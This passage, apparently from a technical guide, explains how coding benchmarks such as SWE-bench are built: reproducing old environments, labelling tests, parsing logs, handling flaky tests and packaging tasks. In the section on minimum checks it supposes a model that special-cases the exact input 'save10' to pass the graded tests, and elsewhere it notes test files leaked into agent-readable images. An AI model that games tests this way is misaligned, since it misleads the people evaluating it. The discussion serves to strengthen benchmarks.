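Old tools can also need different settings from those in current documentation. An engineer at Epoch AI lost a day to a setting that stops pip, Python's package installer, from keeping copies of its downloads. Current documentation says to set it to 1, but the oldest tasks use versions of pip that crash on 1 and need 0 instead. For compatibility, 0 has the same effect in later versions, so the engineer used 0 everywhere.

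### Replaying the project's continuous integration

A project that uses continuous integration has already written instructions for a machine to build it. BugSwarm's software reads these instructions from the project's Travis CI configuration file. It then works through each failing or passing version as follows:

1. It turns the configuration into a script that builds the project and runs the tests.
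2. It finds the container image in which Travis CI originally ran the job.
3. It restores the project's files to the right commit.
4. It runs the script in that image and compares the result with the log that Travis CI kept.

The builders repeat this five times for each pair. The old log is a great advantage because it lists how many tests ran and which failed. Someone who writes a recipe from scratch has no such record and may not notice that some tests fail only because a library is missing.

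But the downloads specified in the configuration may no longer exist. Rubio-González and Devanbu, who helped create BugSwarm, later applied its method to GitHub Actions, GitHub's continuous-integration service. They tried to reproduce about 3,000 recent pairs of failing and passing runs and succeeded with 467, of which 215 could run in isolation.

### Installing packages as of the commit date

Package servers generally record when each version was published. An installer can use these dates to ignore versions newer than the commit, so that a requirement for "1.4 or later" installs 1.5 if that was the newest version at the time. The JavaScript installer npm does this with `--before`, and the Python installer uv does it with `--exclude-newer`. BugSwarm (Tomassi et al.) reports that some dependencies had to be "time-traveled" to an earlier version.

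This approach handles unpinned packages well and requires little knowledge of the project. It cannot restore a deleted package or a dead server, and it does not determine which compiler or operating system to use. The date is also an approximation, since the original developers may have been using libraries installed months earlier.

### Agents that write and test the build script

Language-model agents can do this manual work by reading a project's files, trying to install it and responding to the errors. *Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng et al., 2025) describes an agent that works inside a container and produces a Dockerfile, a list of commands that the program Docker uses to build an image.

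A failed command can leave changes behind, such as some of the packages it was meant to install. The build would stop if the final Dockerfile included that command, but leaving it out could produce a different environment from the one the agent tested. Repo2Run therefore saves a snapshot before each command that could change the environment and restores it if the command fails. An ordinary program then converts the successful commands into a Dockerfile and records the version of every package they installed.

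Hu and colleagues tried this on 420 Python projects with the model GPT-4o. All 420 Dockerfiles built, and the tests could run in 361 of the resulting environments (86.0%). A model that only read each project's README file and wrote a Dockerfile succeeded on 22.1%, and a general coding agent on 9.0%. However, tests that ran and failed also counted as running, so an environment without a database that half the tests need might pass this check and still be useless for a benchmark.

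*SWE-rebench V2* applies the idea on a much larger scale. It uses basic images for each programming language, including several for different Java versions, and has an agent work out the rest of the setup. The agent sets up each project once, at the most recent commit that could become a task, and the same script is reused for all the project's other tasks. For languages such as C++, the script has to recompile the code after each patch, or the tests would run the old program.

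The builders allowed one setup attempt per project, and about one in five succeeded. They began this stage with 583,809 pull requests from 21,692 projects. Setting up the projects and requiring a fail-to-pass test reduced these to 41,349 tasks, and a filter for unclear issues left 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects in 20 languages. Reusing one script saves a lot of computing, but it may fail on older commits if a project has since changed its build system. The collection therefore probably favours recent changes.

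The builders also compared setup methods on 103 tasks from different projects. An attempt counted as successful only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as a setup written by people. A fixed sequence of model calls succeeded on 12.1% of the tasks at the first attempt, and the best agent on 27.1%. With ten attempts, the agent found a correct setup for 62.7%. Retries are worthwhile, but the builders could identify the correct attempt in this experiment by comparing it with the human setup. A builder with a new project has no such reference and must judge by whether the test results look plausible.

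*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, using 334 issues from 40 projects in nine languages. For each issue, an agent had to write a Dockerfile and a test script that failed before the reference patch was applied and passed afterward. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.1, succeeded on 37.7% of the issues.

The software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Averaged over the models, a system of four cooperating agents that retried after failures succeeded on 30.6% of the issues, while a single agent without automatic retries succeeded on 8.9%. The single agent submitted an answer for 22.4% of the issues, so most of its submissions were wrong. The four-agent system failed to build the image in 36% of attempts, but missing dependencies rarely caused problems once an image existed. Go projects had the highest success rate, 54.5%, because Go has a uniform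 system for dependencies and tests.

These three success rates, 86.0%, 27.1% and 37.7%, measure different things, so they do not show that agents have become worse. Stronger models have since been released, and current agents would probably do better. But Repo2Run's projects dated from 2024 and Multi-Docker-Eval's pull requests from after July 2025, so most of the necessary servers were still running. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent could rebuild a commit from 2015.

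### Recipes and stored images

A Docker image holds the files produced by following a recipe's instructions on a particular day. People often treat the recipe and the image as equivalent because Docker uses both. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) measured the difference using 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023.

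Less than two years later, 72% of the recipes still produced an image. For 1,096 of these, the researchers could compare the packages in the new image with those in the original. Only 70 pairs had identical package versions, and in half of the pairs at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Such changes are more dangerous for a benchmark than a failed build, because a changed library can make a passing test fail without any warning.

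Storing the image avoids this problem as long as somebody keeps it. Malka and colleagues found records of 3,620 images that the original builds had uploaded, but 2,079 of them were no longer available. An image is also hard to inspect or modify. If a builder needs to correct one library, the recipe shows where. Publishing both the image and the recipe therefore makes sense, and *SWE-rebench V2* does this for its 32,079 main tasks. It also released about 120,000 other tasks as recipes without stored images, and many of these will probably stop working sooner.

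Several other safeguards preserve part of an environment:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | Lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need | Somebody may delete a package; the compiler and operating system may change |
| Vendored dependencies | Keeps copies of the libraries with the project's code | The compiler and operating system may change |
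| Image digest | Identifies an image by a code calculated from its contents | Somebody may delete the image |
| Offline build | Blocks the network, so that a missing file causes an immediate error | Results may still depend on the date or the processor |

A digest identifies an image more reliably than a tag, the image's readable label, because the owner can move a tag to a different image. Epoch AI's SWE-bench images, for example, all have the tag "latest". Anyone who wants to repeat an evaluation exactly should also record the digests.

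Even careful pinning has limits. Malka and colleagues checked the recipes against common advice, such as naming exact versions, and found that following it explained only about 5% of the variation in which recipes still built. They suggest Nix and Guix, package managers that describe all the inputs of a build, as a stronger alternative. These tools can also produce images that Docker can run.

### The dependencies missing from BugSwarm's images

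BugSwarm shows that a container can appear complete when it isn't. Tomassi and colleagues called its entries "durably reproducible" because each was a stored image containing the operating system, both versions of the code and the scripts to build them. They admitted that nobody could guarantee reproducibility forever.

Durieux and Abreu objected that the images did not include the projects' own libraries. The build script downloaded these each time it ran, so an entry could fail if a library disappeared or changed. They recommended that benchmark builders put all dependencies in the image. Tomassi and Rubio-González did not address this objection in their reply.

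Four years after the original paper, Rubio-González's own study with Zhu confirmed the critics' claims. Over the study's 13 months, 62.6% of the entries broke at least once and 15.3% broke repeatedly. On average, 32 more entries stopped working between consecutive runs.

To let later builds reuse downloaded files, Zhu and Rubio-González configured each project's build tool to save its downloads in a folder inside the image, ran the build once with a network connection, and then switched the tool to offline mode if it had one. This worked for 1,700 of the 1,795 entries and made the images only 5.1% larger on average.

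Even with saved libraries, some entries still needed the internet because their scripts fetched system packages or their tests contacted outside services. The researchers got 1,257 of the entries to run offline. Over the next eight months, at least 95% of these worked in every run, compared with 82% to 87% of the entries with saved libraries. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the offline group excludes entries whose tests need the internet. Still, benchmark builders can easily check for such dependencies by disconnecting the network before they publish an image.

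### Clock, locale and processor

A container normally uses the clock of the machine that runs it. A test that uses a security certificate valid until 2022 will therefore fail in 2026 even if every file is the same. Zhu and Rubio-González traced some of the test failures they left unpatched to an expired access key and a bad security certificate. Builders can give the tests a false date, but this may break other programs that need the real one.

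Docker's `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` setting standardises the dates stamped on files during a build, which helps two builds produce identical images. It does not change the time that a test reads from the system clock. None of the builds that Malka and colleagues examined used the setting.

The *locale* is a group of settings for language and region. It affects, for instance, how a program sorts accented letters and whether it writes one and a half as 1.5 or 1,5. A test that compares text exactly can fail if these settings differ from the developers'. A builder can prevent this by fixing the locale, time zone and text encoding in the image.

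The processor is harder to fix because compiled programs run only on the type of processor they were compiled for. Epoch AI built 2,290 of SWE-bench's 2,294 images for x86_64, the usual type in servers. For arm64, which recent Apple computers use, it provides only 1,819 images and has not tested them. A computer can emulate another type of processor, but programs then run more slowly, and tests with time limits may fail. An evaluation should therefore use the same type of processor that the builder used to check the tests.

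### Storage and speed

Storing thousands of complete file systems separately would take up a lot of space. Docker reduces the space needed by storing each image as a stack of *layers*, each recording the files that one build step added or changed. Images with the same lower layers share a single copy of them.

Size estimates are too high when people count shared layers more than once. SWE-bench's builders estimated about 2,000 GB for all its images, but Epoch AI counted each layer once and got 684 GiB (about 734 GB). Similarly, in the BugSwarm dispute, Durieux and Abreu estimated that the collection needed 3,680 GB of disk space, and Tomassi and Rubio-González replied that the distinct layers came to 2,246 GB.

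SWE-bench's images have three levels: a base with the operating system, an environment with the dependencies of one project version, and the code for one task. The task level is stored separately for each task, so Epoch AI moved what it could to the environment level, which tasks can share. Moving Django's entire Git history reduced the task level of a typical Django image from 330 MB to 40 MB. Some Matplotlib images installed 1.9 GB of typesetting and other software for each task, and the same change reduced this to 110 MB.

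The 2,290 images shrank from 684 to 67 GiB, and the 500 for SWE-bench Verified from 189 to 30 GiB. With these images already built, Epoch AI ran all 500 Verified tasks on one machine with 32 processor cores in 62 minutes for one model, and in 63 and 70 minutes for two others. Each model could use at most 300,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, and an agent that works for longer would take more time even with small images.

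LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) describes a different arrangement for Verified. LogicStar, a company that develops coding agents, put each project's tasks in chronological order and stored only what had changed since the previous one:

```
task from March:   all the project's files
task from April:   March + the files that changed
task from June:    April + the files that changed
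```

Git packs most of a project's history into one large file. Each new version of that file would have added another full copy to the Docker images, so LogicStar split the history into a separate piece for each task. Putting the latest history in a shared layer would have given agents access to later commits, including the fixes. Docker allows at most 125 layers per image, so Django needed two chains of layers.

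The images shrank about eightfold on disk, from 240 to 31 GiB, which is almost the same size as Epoch AI's 30 GiB. LogicStar then compressed them together into a single 5 GiB archive. The "50x" in the title compares this archive with the original uncompressed images. The archive mainly helps people who rent a new machine for each evaluation, because it downloads in under a minute on a fast connection. Someone who wants to run only one task late in the chain gains less, because its image depends on every earlier layer.

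## Running the tests on both versions to label them

Once the old code runs, a builder can find out which tests detect the change. Jimenez and colleagues used this procedure for every SWE-bench candidate:

```
1. restore the before tree and install the project
2. apply the test patch
3. run the tests and save the log          ("before" results)
4. apply the reference patch
5. run the same tests and save the log     ("after" results)
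6. compare the two results of each test
```

They discarded a candidate if any step failed, which removed about half of them in a typical project. Checks on the logs removed more.

Benchmark builders apply the test patch before the first run because most tests that detect the change do not exist in the earlier version of the repository. The "before" results therefore come from old code with new tests, a combination the project itself may never have run.

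Builders also have to choose which tests to run. Jimenez and colleagues ran every test in the files that the test patch edits. *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,632 tasks in seven languages, runs each project's whole test suite, as does SWE-rebench V2. A full run catches breakage elsewhere in the project. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a model's patch for a Django task that passes the tests in the edited test files but fails an older test elsewhere.

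Running every test is slower, though, and can overload the machine. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and found that the grader for Go projects ran every test in the repository. Limiting it to the relevant packages on 253 tasks eliminated timeouts and out-of-memory crashes.

### The four labels

Each test either passes or fails on each of the two versions, so there are four possible labels. Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes that customers type in lower case. The reference patch makes the shop ignore case, and the test patch adds two tests to a file that already has four.

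| Test | Without the reference patch | With it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: accepts "save10" | fail | pass | fail-to-pass |
| New: rejects an empty code | pass | pass | pass-to-pass |
| Old: accepts "SAVE10" | pass | pass | pass-to-pass |
| Old: rejects an expired code | pass | pass | pass-to-pass |
| Old: fetches today's exchange rate | fail | fail | fail-to-fail |
| Old: replies within 50 milliseconds | pass | fail | pass-to-fail |

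A model that simply accepted every code would pass the fail-to-pass test but fail the pass-to-pass test for expired codes.

A *fail-to-fail* test fails even with the developers' own solution, here because the container has no network connection. Its result therefore can't be used to distinguish good patches from bad ones. A *pass-to-fail* test suggests either that the developers broke something or that the result depends on chance, as it does for the timing test. SWE-bench stores all four lists but uses only the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests for grading.

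The empty-code test is new, yet it is pass-to-pass because the old code already handled that case. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, notes that a label describes how a test behaves on a particular pair of trees. The test's source code doesn't determine the label, and the same test may have a different one in another task.

Some builders use the ungraded labels to filter out tasks. Zan and colleagues discard a whole task if any test passes without the reference patch and fails with it, so one slow reply would eliminate the shop task. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of SWE-rebench V2, requires at least one test in the test patch to fail before the reference patch is applied and all of them to pass afterward. Such rules are sensible when candidates are plentiful, but a builder with few might prefer to drop the unreliable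 test and keep the task.

### New tests that the old code cannot build

The procedure assumes that the new tests can run on the old code. Suppose the shop's developers had put their repair in a new function, `normalise_code`, and imported it at the top of the test file. The old code doesn't have that function, so in Python the import fails when the test runner loads the file, and none of the six tests runs. In a compiled language, the compiler rejects the unknown name and may not produce a test program, which would also stop tests in other files.

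With the reference patch, everything builds and runs. A labelling program that treats missing results as failures will label nearly every test as fail-to-pass, including the one for expired codes, which is unrelated to the change.

*SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a case from attrs, a Python library for writing classes. The developers added a function called `to_bool` and a test that imports it. The test run crashed before any test started without the reference patch, and all 21 tests passed with it. A model that named its function `to_boolean` would fail, however well the function worked. *SWE-Factory* calls this pattern *error2pass*. It accounted for 60 of the 778 cases (8%) that an automatic check had accepted as going from failure to success.

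The problem is much larger in some compiled languages. Zan and colleagues record a separate status for tests that produce no result. These are the averages per task for five of their projects:

| Project | Tasks | Passed both times | Failed, then passed | No result, then passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dayjs (JavaScript) | 56 | 60.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| GitHub's command-line tool (Go) | 397 | 1,997.0 | 2.9 | 31.0 |
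| clap (Rust) | 132 | 489.5 | 3.1 | 378.8 |
| tokio (Rust) | 25 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 287.4 |
| nlohmann/json (C++) | 55 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 42.9 |

Failed builds probably explain most but not all of the last column. Rust developers often write tests in the same file as the code, so the reference patch may have added some of these tests. The table also conflicts with the stated rule that every task needs a test that fails and then passes. An average of 0.0 over 55 tasks is possible only if the builders accepted missing results as failures.

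This kind of wrong label can let unsuitable tasks into the benchmark. Builders require a fail-to-pass test as evidence that the tests detect the change, but after a failed build every test in the file meets that requirement, even if none of them checks the new behaviour. The labels also no longer show whether the old tests worked before the change. A wrong label does not change a grade by itself, since a solution must pass both the fail-to-pass and the pass-to-pass tests.

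A third run on the untouched before tree recovers this information:

| | Before tree | With the test patch | With both patches | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test for expired codes | pass | no result | pass | pass-to-pass |
| New test for "save10" | does not exist | no result | pass | fail-to-pass |

Zan and colleagues make all three runs, and so does the pipeline behind *SWE-Bench++*. If a missing name breaks the build once the test patch is applied, that pipeline classifies the task as a feature request and labels only the newly added tests fail-to-pass. This keeps many feature requests that other builders discard. However, a model still has to guess the new names unless the instruction supplies them. Tests that require such guesses are one form of the overspecified tests discussed later.

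Jimenez and colleagues found and excluded such tasks by searching the "before" logs for `ImportError` and `AttributeError`, the errors Python raises when it cannot find a module or an attribute. The search is simple but too broad. If a bug makes a program crash with an `AttributeError`, a good test for that bug will put the same word in the log, and the search will exclude a fair task. Wang, Wang and Nie record compilation failures and failed tests as separate outcomes, so the two groups can be examined separately.

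### Reading results from logs

Test runners usually print their results for people to read. A program called a *parser* has to turn this text into a list of tests and outcomes. For pytest, a common Python test runner, the relevant lines look like this:

```
PASSED tests/test_codes.py::test_expired_code
FAILED tests/test_codes.py::test_lowercase_code
```

Log formats differ, so Jimenez and colleagues wrote parsers for individual projects. A parser must also find the same name for a test in both logs, or the results can't be compared. Zan and colleagues found tests whose names were in lower case in one log and upper case in the other, so they converted all names to lower case. They excluded tasks whose test names contained the time or a random suffix. In some Java projects, several threads printed at once, and their lines became so mixed up that no fixed rule could separate them.

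Parser errors can survive in a widely used benchmark for a long time. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that the parser for Jest, a JavaScript test runner, assigned some tests to the wrong file and dropped failures. This affected 47 tasks. The parser also cut off test titles at the first parenthesis. It needed to remove the running time that Jest prints after each title, but titles can contain parentheses too, as in this invented example:

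```
printed:     ✓ applies discount (members) (3 ms)
             ✕ applies discount (guests) (2 ms)

read as:     applies discount    pass
             applies discount    fail
```

The two tests now have the same name, so one result can overwrite the other. The grader may accept a broken solution if the pass is kept, or attribute the failure to the wrong test if the failure is kept. The corrected parser removes only the time at the end.

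Dan and colleagues found related faults in the lists and programs around the parser:

- In 16 tasks, the fail-to-pass list named a whole file instead of individual tests, so any unrelated failure in that file would reject a correct solution. They discarded these tasks.
- A test in Teleport, a remote-access program, skipped itself because the image lacked a piece of security software. The grader counted the skipped test as a failure.
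- A tool that runs Python tests in parallel started up to 128 processes for small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". They limited it to four.

SWE-bench's parsers needed corrections as well, which the researchers behind UTBoost, a project to strengthen the benchmark's tests, later made.

Many test runners can also write their results to a structured file, usually in XML, which is easier to parse reliably than printed output. *SWE-rebench V2* uses these files where it can, for example in Scala projects, where the order and names of tests in the printed output can vary between runs. Otherwise, a language model writes a parser from the logs of a successful run. If the parser fails on other logs, the model generates a new one, up to five times. One or two parsers are enough for most projects, but C and C++ projects often need more because they use several test runners with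 different formats.

SWE-Bench++ also relies on generated parsers for unusual formats, and without them it would have lost about 16% of its tasks. Its pipeline tests each parser well by having a model change an assertion in the project's tests so that it must fail, then checking that the parser reports the failure. A check like this would probably have revealed that the Jest parser was dropping failures.

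SWE-Factory avoids parsing test output by using the *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Test runners conventionally return 0 if every test passed and another number if anything went wrong. In the paper's manual check of 2,085 test reports, the exit code matched the overall result every time.

But an exit code describes the whole run. In the shop example, the exchange-rate test fails both times, so both runs return a non-zero code and the reference patch appears to have had no effect. Exit codes also don't distinguish a failed test from a crash, which is why the 60 error2pass cases went undetected. They are useful for checking a parser's totals, but they cannot label individual tests.

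### What flaky tests do to labels and grades

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code, for instance because it depends on timing, random numbers or a network. Suppose an old test unrelated to the change fails in 5% of runs. Over the two labelling runs, it has about a 90% chance of being labelled pass-to-pass and a 4.75% chance each of being labelled fail-to-pass or pass-to-fail. If a project has ten such tests and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is labelled fail-to-pass is 1 − 0.9525^10, or about 39%. A candidate could therefore become a task even if its new tests don't detect the change.

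A flaky test usually gets the pass-to-pass label and later causes correct solutions to fail. Benchmark builders try to prevent this by repeating the run with the reference patch. A test that fails with probability *p* passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 5%, it passes three runs in a row with probability 0.95^3, or about 86%.

If a task has *m* tests and a correct solution fails each one independently with probability *p*, it fails at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With ten tests and *p* = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

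Running the tests three times and discarding any task whose results differ removes most of the least reliable tasks but leaves many mildly unreliable ones. If a task has ten tests that each fail at random 5% of the time, the probability that all ten pass in all three runs is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A task with only one such test is much more likely to survive, but it rejects only one correct solution in twenty.

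These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If all ten use the same slow database, they may fail together. A correct solution then fails 5% of the time instead of 40%, but three validation runs miss the problem 86% of the time instead of 21%.

Even very rare random test failures matter when a benchmark grades on a full test suite. Multi-SWE-bench's 174 tasks from Material UI, a library of website components, average about 5,000 pass-to-pass tests each. If each test failed independently once in 100,000 runs, a correct solution would fail about 5% of the time.

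Flakiness seems to affect a small but significant share of tasks. SWE-rebench V2 ran its 33,049 remaining candidates three times, and 970 of them (2.9%) gave inconsistent results. In BugSwarm, results varied between runs for 4.6% of pairs. Both figures are minimums, because a test that rarely fails will usually pass every time in a handful of runs.

Current pipelines commonly run the tests three times, and SWE-Bench++ uses a separate container for each run. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to find bugs as well as fix them, runs the tests ten times. It excludes any old test that fails even once, and drops the whole candidate if one of its hidden tests ever fails with the reference patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu used 20 runs to check whether a test that seemed to expose a faulty patch was merely flaky.

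Researchers who study flaky tests run them far more times. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a system that repairs flaky tests at Uber, ran each test 1,000 times to collect a failing run, even though Uber already knew that these tests were flaky. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes 10,000 runs for each version of Qiskit Terra, a quantum computing toolkit, the same number used in an earlier project, FlakeFlagger. The Qiskit researchers caution that even 10,000 runs do not guarantee finding every rare case.

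The formula above gives the chance that a flaky test fails at least once during validation:

| Runs | Fails 5% of the time | Fails 1% of the time | Fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A builder needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting a test that fails 5% of the time, and 299 runs for one that fails 1% of the time. That many runs may be practical for a benchmark of 500 tasks with tests that finish quickly, but hardly for 32,000 tasks with full suites.

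Test results can also depend on how heavily the machine is loaded. Zan and colleagues traced some unstable Java and C results to too many threads running at once, so they ran fewer tests in parallel. A builder who validates tasks one at a time on an idle machine may miss many failures that could appear when a user runs a hundred containers at once. Validation runs should therefore put the machine under about the same load as a real evaluation.

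### Minimum checks before accepting a task

Before publishing a task, a builder should run at least these checks with the final image and grader:

1. The reference patch passes every graded test.
2. An empty patch, which changes nothing, fails at least one graded test.
3. Repeated runs of both give the same results.

The first two checks are both needed, because a broken grader that accepts everything will still pass the reference patch, and one that rejects everything will still fail the empty patch. Dan and colleagues ran both checks on all 642 tasks in their repaired benchmark. On every task, the reference patch passed and the empty patch failed.

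The labels already come from runs with and without the reference patch, so a different result in these checks points to a change or a fault, such as a newer library, a faulty parser or a flaky test. SWE-bench stores the reference patch's results so that nobody has to run it again at evaluation time. This saves computing, but users who never rerun the patch will not notice if their environment has started to give different results.

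Rerunning published benchmarks has revealed problems. According to *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), the builders of TDD-Bench Verified reran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and kept 449. In the other 51, the tests had no measurable coverage or did not go from failing to passing. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports that researchers started with 293 Java tasks from two benchmarks and had 250 left after removing duplicates and tasks without a working fail-to-pass test.

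These losses show that fail-to-pass labels depend on the software that produces them, so anyone who builds a new grader should derive the labels again. TDD-Bench runs only the tests that the test patch added or changed, whereas SWE-bench runs every test in the edited files. A task can therefore meet SWE-bench's conditions and fail TDD-Bench's, so the losses do not show that 10% of Verified is unusable.

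Requiring at least one pass-to-pass test is another safeguard that takes little effort. StatePortal uses such tests to show that a test suite ran properly but missed a bug. In a mined benchmark, a pass-to-pass test shows that at least some of the old code could build and run with the new tests. Multi-SWE-bench's two tasks from serde, a Rust library for converting data, would not meet this requirement. They average 294.5 tests that had no result at first and none that passed both times.

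All these checks use only the reference patch and an empty patch, so they do not show how the tests treat other solutions. In the shop example, a model could add a special case for the exact text "save10" and pass every graded test, although the shop would still reject "Save10". If the test file imported `normalise_code`, a model that fixed the bug with a function of another name would fail. In both cases, the reference patch would still pass and the empty patch would still fail, however many times the builder ran them.

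## Packaging a task and grading an answer

By this stage a builder has a reference patch, a test patch, the lists of tests that count toward the grade, and an image in which the old code runs. Other people should be able to run the task on their own machines years later and reach the same verdict on the same answer. That depends on what the builder publishes and how the harness handles the agent's work.

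### What a task has to contain

SWE-bench publishes each task as one row of a table. The row has twelve fields, which NVIDIA's *aiq.data_models.swe_bench_model* lists as the input format of a program that runs the benchmark. Harbor, a newer framework from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, gives each task a directory instead. Harbor's *Overview* describes this layout:

```
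instruction.md     what the agent reads
task.toml          the manifest, a file of settings
environment/       the recipe for the image
solution/          the reference solution
tests/             test.sh and the files it needs
```

The two formats keep the parts of a task in different places:

| Part | Why a task needs it | SWE-bench | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and dates | To match results to tasks and judge which models could have seen the fix in training | `instance_id`, `created_at` | `name`; dates are optional |
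| Before tree | To give every agent the same starting point | `repo`, `base_commit` | In the image |
| Image and build recipe | To preserve the environment and let people repair it | `version`, `environment_setup_commit`; the recipes are in the harness | `docker_image`, `environment/` |
| Instruction | To tell the agent what to do | `problem_statement` | `instruction.md` |
| Reference patch | To check that the task is solvable | `patch` | `solution/` |
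| Test patch | To add the hidden tests | `test_patch` | `tests/` |
| Test lists | To decide which results count | `FAIL_TO_PASS`, `PASS_TO_PASS` | `tests/` |
| Test command and log parser | To run the tests and read the results | In the harness | `tests/test.sh` |
| Time and resource limits | To give every agent the same conditions | Options of the harness | `task.toml` |
| Licence | To show who may redistribute the code | No field | Optional |

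SWE-bench's `hints_text` field contains optional hints from the issue, according to Hazy Research's *Coding Datasets*. Hints can make a task easier, so scores with and without them are not comparable.

SWE-bench keeps installation instructions, test commands and parsers in the harness's code, so a dataset row alone is not enough to run a task. This makes repairs easy, since a corrected parser works at once for every task that uses it. But an update to the harness can change the grade of an old answer, so a score should be published with the harness version. SWE-rebench moved more of this information into the data. A copy on Hugging Face has extra columns for the image name, installation settings, exact package versions and licence. The licence column has 56 different values, so a single licence statement would not cover the whole collection.

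A Harbor task includes its own commands, so it does not depend on one harness. Pier, a variant of Harbor, can run the same task directories, and so can software from Prime Intellect if the task has a single step. The drawback is that a fix common to all tasks has to be made in every directory. When Dan and colleagues improved the grading of SWE-Bench Pro, they made identical changes to files in all 642 tasks.

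Harbor's separate `tests` folder prevents the common mistake of copying tests into the image, where an agent could read them. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, builders who used the older format sometimes did this. Dan and colleagues repaired 40 SWE-Bench Pro images, some of which also contained leaked test files and fixtures.

The script `test.sh` has to write a number to a file, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sample script in Harbor's *Task Structure* writes 1 if the test runner's exit code is 0. An exit code covers the whole run, so the script for a mined task should instead compare each test's result with the two test lists.

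Datacurve's *DeepSWE* shows how a repository task fits into the format. The manifest names the base commit and a ready-made image, and the Dockerfile is a backup in case the image disappears. The grader applies `test.patch` after the agent has finished. It never uses the reference solution, which is only for people and AI systems that review the task. SWE-bench Verified is also available in this format, and Harbor publishes runs that compare the repackaged version with the original.

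### An example manifest

A manifest for the Django login task could look like this, with invented image names and limits:

```
schema_version = "1.4"
artifacts = ["/tmp/change.diff"]      # what the grader receives

[task]
name = "example/django-11451"
version = "1.0.0"

[metadata]                            # any fields the builder wants
repository = "django/django"
base_commit = "<commit identifier>"
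fix_merged = "2019-06-10"
licence = "BSD-3-Clause"

[environment]                         # where the agent works
docker_image = "example/django-11451@sha256:<digest>"
cpus = 2
memory_mb = 4096

[agent]
timeout_sec = 3000

[verifier]                            # the grader
environment_mode = "separate"
timeout_sec = 600

[verifier.environment]                # the same files plus the tests
docker_image = "example/django-11451-grader@sha256:<digest>"
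cpus = 2
memory_mb = 4096
```

The task would also need a short command that writes the agent's changes to `change.diff` once the agent stops. The example in Harbor's *Core Concepts* identifies the image by a tag, which is less reliable than the digests used here.

According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, the person who runs the benchmark can treat the manifest's resource figures as a ceiling, a reservation or both. With a reservation alone, a test that needs 6 GB of memory might pass on a quiet machine and crash on a busy one. If the manifest gives no figures, the cloud provider's defaults apply. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore report the limits used.

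Time limits vary between evaluations of the same benchmark. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety allowed the agent 100 minutes per task and the grader another 100, with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Dan and colleagues allowed the agent 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit on 78 of the 642 tasks, but 65 of the unfinished patches passed. More time could have raised its score by at most the other 13 tasks, or two percentage points.

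### One evaluation run

A careful harness evaluates an agent in seven steps:

1. It starts a container from the task's image and gives the agent the instruction.
2. It lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands until the agent stops or runs out of time.
3. It saves the agent's changes to the before tree as a diff.
4. It starts a second container from the original image and applies the diff.
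5. It restores the test files and applies the test patch.
6. It runs the tests and extracts the results from the log.
7. It compares the results with the test lists, then saves the verdict and the logs.

Dan and colleagues stop the agent a minute before the time limit and grade whatever patch exists then. Before taking the diff, they *stage* the changes, which means marking them for the next commit. An ordinary Git diff leaves out files the agent has just created, so without staging, a solution with a new module would be incomplete.

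SWE-bench's own harness covers only steps 4 to 7. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, each answer consists of the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. Researchers can therefore use any agent on their own machines, but the harness has no record of how the agent produced the patch or what help it had.

Grading SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, takes 15 to 30 minutes on a computer with 16 processor cores, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*. The harness can also grade the reference patches, which lets a new user quickly check the installation.

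For each task, the harness saves the patch, the test script, the full test output, a log of its own actions and a report of the result. Other researchers can use these files to distinguish a wrong answer from a failed run. If they later find a fault in the parser, they can also parse the saved output again without repeating the run.

A task has no result if its patch does not apply, its container does not start or its tests time out. The harness's summary counts these cases as errors. It also flags failures that the environment probably caused, such as a browser that never started, but still includes them in the totals for unresolved tasks and errors, so they can lower a model's score. During the run, the screen may show "0 failed" even though a task has no result, because that line counts only crashes of the harness itself.

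If a researcher corrects a patch and grades it again under the same run name, the harness returns the stored result for the old patch instead of grading the new one.

Rerunning a failed attempt is reasonable if the machine broke down, but it can also give a model a second chance. In an experiment with three models and three agent programs, Dan and colleagues reran attempts that had timed out or lost their machine, unless the attempt had passed. They applied this rule to all nine combinations, which keeps the comparison fair, but the scores are probably slightly higher than they would be with a single attempt.

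### What a diff leaves out

A diff records changes to the contents of the project's files and little else. It does not include packages the agent installed, servers it started, rows it added to a database or files outside the repository. It also normally omits files that Git is configured to ignore. Git records whether a file is executable, but not its owner or other permissions.

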